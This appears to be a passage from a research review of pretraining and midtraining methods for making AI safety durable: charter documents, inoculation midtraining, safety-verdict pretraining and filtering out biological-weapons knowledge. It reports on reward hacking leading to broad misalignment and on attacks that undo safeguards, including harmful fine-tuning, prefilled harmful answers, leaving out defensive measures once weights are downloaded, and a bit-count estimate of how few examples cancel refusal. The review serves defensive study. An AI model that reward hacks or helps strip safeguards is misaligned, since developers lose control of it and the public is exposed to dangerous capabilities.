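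Rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning carried over only partly. Even when every fine-tuning example followed the charter, the large model obeyed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model whose training did not include the charter. The gain shrank when the team replaced worked examples of these rules in the documents with general descriptions. In a second setting, a fictional programming language, models followed the rules that were missing from the fine-tuning less often as fine-tuning went on. Most of the experiments used one training run per condition, and both settings are much simpler than a real model's training.

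Some traits survive further training better than others. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026) used character training to give models two preferences, one about cheese and one for America, and then applied more reinforcement learning. After training on harmless prompts, the models still showed the cheese preference at least 90% of the time, but showed the preference for America between 18.8% and 89.0% of the time.

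Developers can also use midtraining to try to limit what a model learns from bad data. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents they had written about a "quarantine" mode in which AIs misbehave. They then trained it on harmful advice labelled as belonging to that mode. Outside quarantine mode, the model gave risky advice 31.5 percentage points less often than one without the treatment. The method did not work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and it did no better than inoculation prompting, which needs no midtraining.

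*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking (earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the task) as compatible with good behaviour. The documents did not prevent the model from becoming broadly misaligned when it learned to reward hack. However, it saw them only after instruction training, not during pretraining.

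### Practising self-checks

Pretraining can give a model practice at judging text instead of describing good behaviour to it. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, June 2026) introduced *safety reflection pretraining*, in which a small classifier reads the training text in pieces of up to about 100 words. After each piece, it inserts a verdict that the text is safe or that it is unsafe in a particular way. The text stops after an unsafe verdict. The model learns to produce these verdicts as it writes, and fine-tuning continues to train this habit.

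This addresses shallowness in tokens directly, because the training encourages the model to stop at many points in a response, not only at the first word. When given the start of a harmful answer, a model with 1.7 billion weights pretrained this way on 100 billion tokens continued it much less often than a conventionally trained model did.

Another version learned the verdicts only during fine-tuning. It recognised 80% of unsafe responses, compared with 91% for the model that had practised throughout pretraining. Both versions stayed safe after fine-tuning on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data quickly erased the habit in the version that had learned it late, but not in the other. Because the two models were the same size and type, this is some of the clearest evidence that earlier training makes a safety behaviour harder to undo.

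However, this resistance depended on the developer mixing about 30 of its own examples into the attacker's data and prompting the model to begin with a verdict. After harmful fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers 7.0% of the time with these measures and 79.5% of the time without them. Someone who downloads the weights can leave both measures out.

### Removing knowledge

Pretraining has produced more durable results when the aim was to keep specific knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text after removing material related to biological weapons. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on such material, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood, and the filtering did not measurably reduce their other abilities. However, the models could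 still use dangerous information in the prompt, and fine-tuning combined with such prompts defeated every defence the team tried.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine from the training data instead of whole documents. Filtering worked better in larger models. The largest needed about 7,000 times as much compute to learn medicine as it would have without filtering.

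Filtering pretraining data seems less effective for dispositions than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested another team's models, pretrained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models pretrained on unfiltered data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge.

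Supplying knowledge a model lacks can take far more information than reversing its preference for refusing. Suppose a dangerous procedure has 1,000 details that a model can't guess, each a choice among 16 options. An attacker has to supply all 4,000 bits. A million-to-one preference for refusing over complying amounts to only about 20 bits, and if each harmful example is twice as likely under compliance, 20 examples cancel it. But a model can still work out bad behaviour that was left out of its training data. In an artificial world of drugs and their effects, Li and colleagues removed every statement about how to cause a harmful effect but kept the facts about side effects. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still answered 43% of requests to cause harm. Removing the facts about side effects too brought this close to zero, but cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%.

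### What the interventions cost

The amounts of text involved differ by a factor of thousands.

| Intervention | Text involved | Needs a new pretraining run? |
|---|---|---|
| Stories about an AI with good values (Kutasov and colleagues) | 14 million tokens in the smallest test | No |
| Documents about a charter (Baines and colleagues) | 190 million tokens in the main test | No |
| Documents about aligned AI (OpenAI) | 340 million tokens | No |
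| Documents about aligned AI (Tice and colleagues) | 500 million tokens late, or 5.5 billion throughout | Only if throughout |
| Safety verdicts (Li and colleagues) | 100 billion tokens annotated | Yes |
| Filtering out dangerous biology (O'Brien and colleagues) | 550 billion tokens screened | Yes |

None of these requires much human labour, because other models write the documents or label the text. Screening 550 billion tokens took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. The larger drawback is that a developer who wants to change the filter or the verdicts has to pretrain again. Each pretraining run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, even though their models were small. Adding the documents also lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points.

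Training on more text did not reliably make the change deeper. Filtering and safety verdicts, which are applied throughout pretraining, lasted longest under hostile training, although the verdicts did so only with the developer's help. Among the document methods, 14 million tokens of stories improved behaviour in situations far from the stories' subject, while 340 million tokens of scenarios made no difference on average on agentic tasks.

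Better data can also make alignment training generalise more widely. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 30 million tokens in which an AI declined temptations much like those in their test, and misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the model's values, it fell to about 3%. They then used 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. This lowered the rate to about 1%, and the model also did best on a broader assessment of alignment. So a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning on giving advice also improved how the model acted. They did not report how much opposing training it would take to reverse the change.
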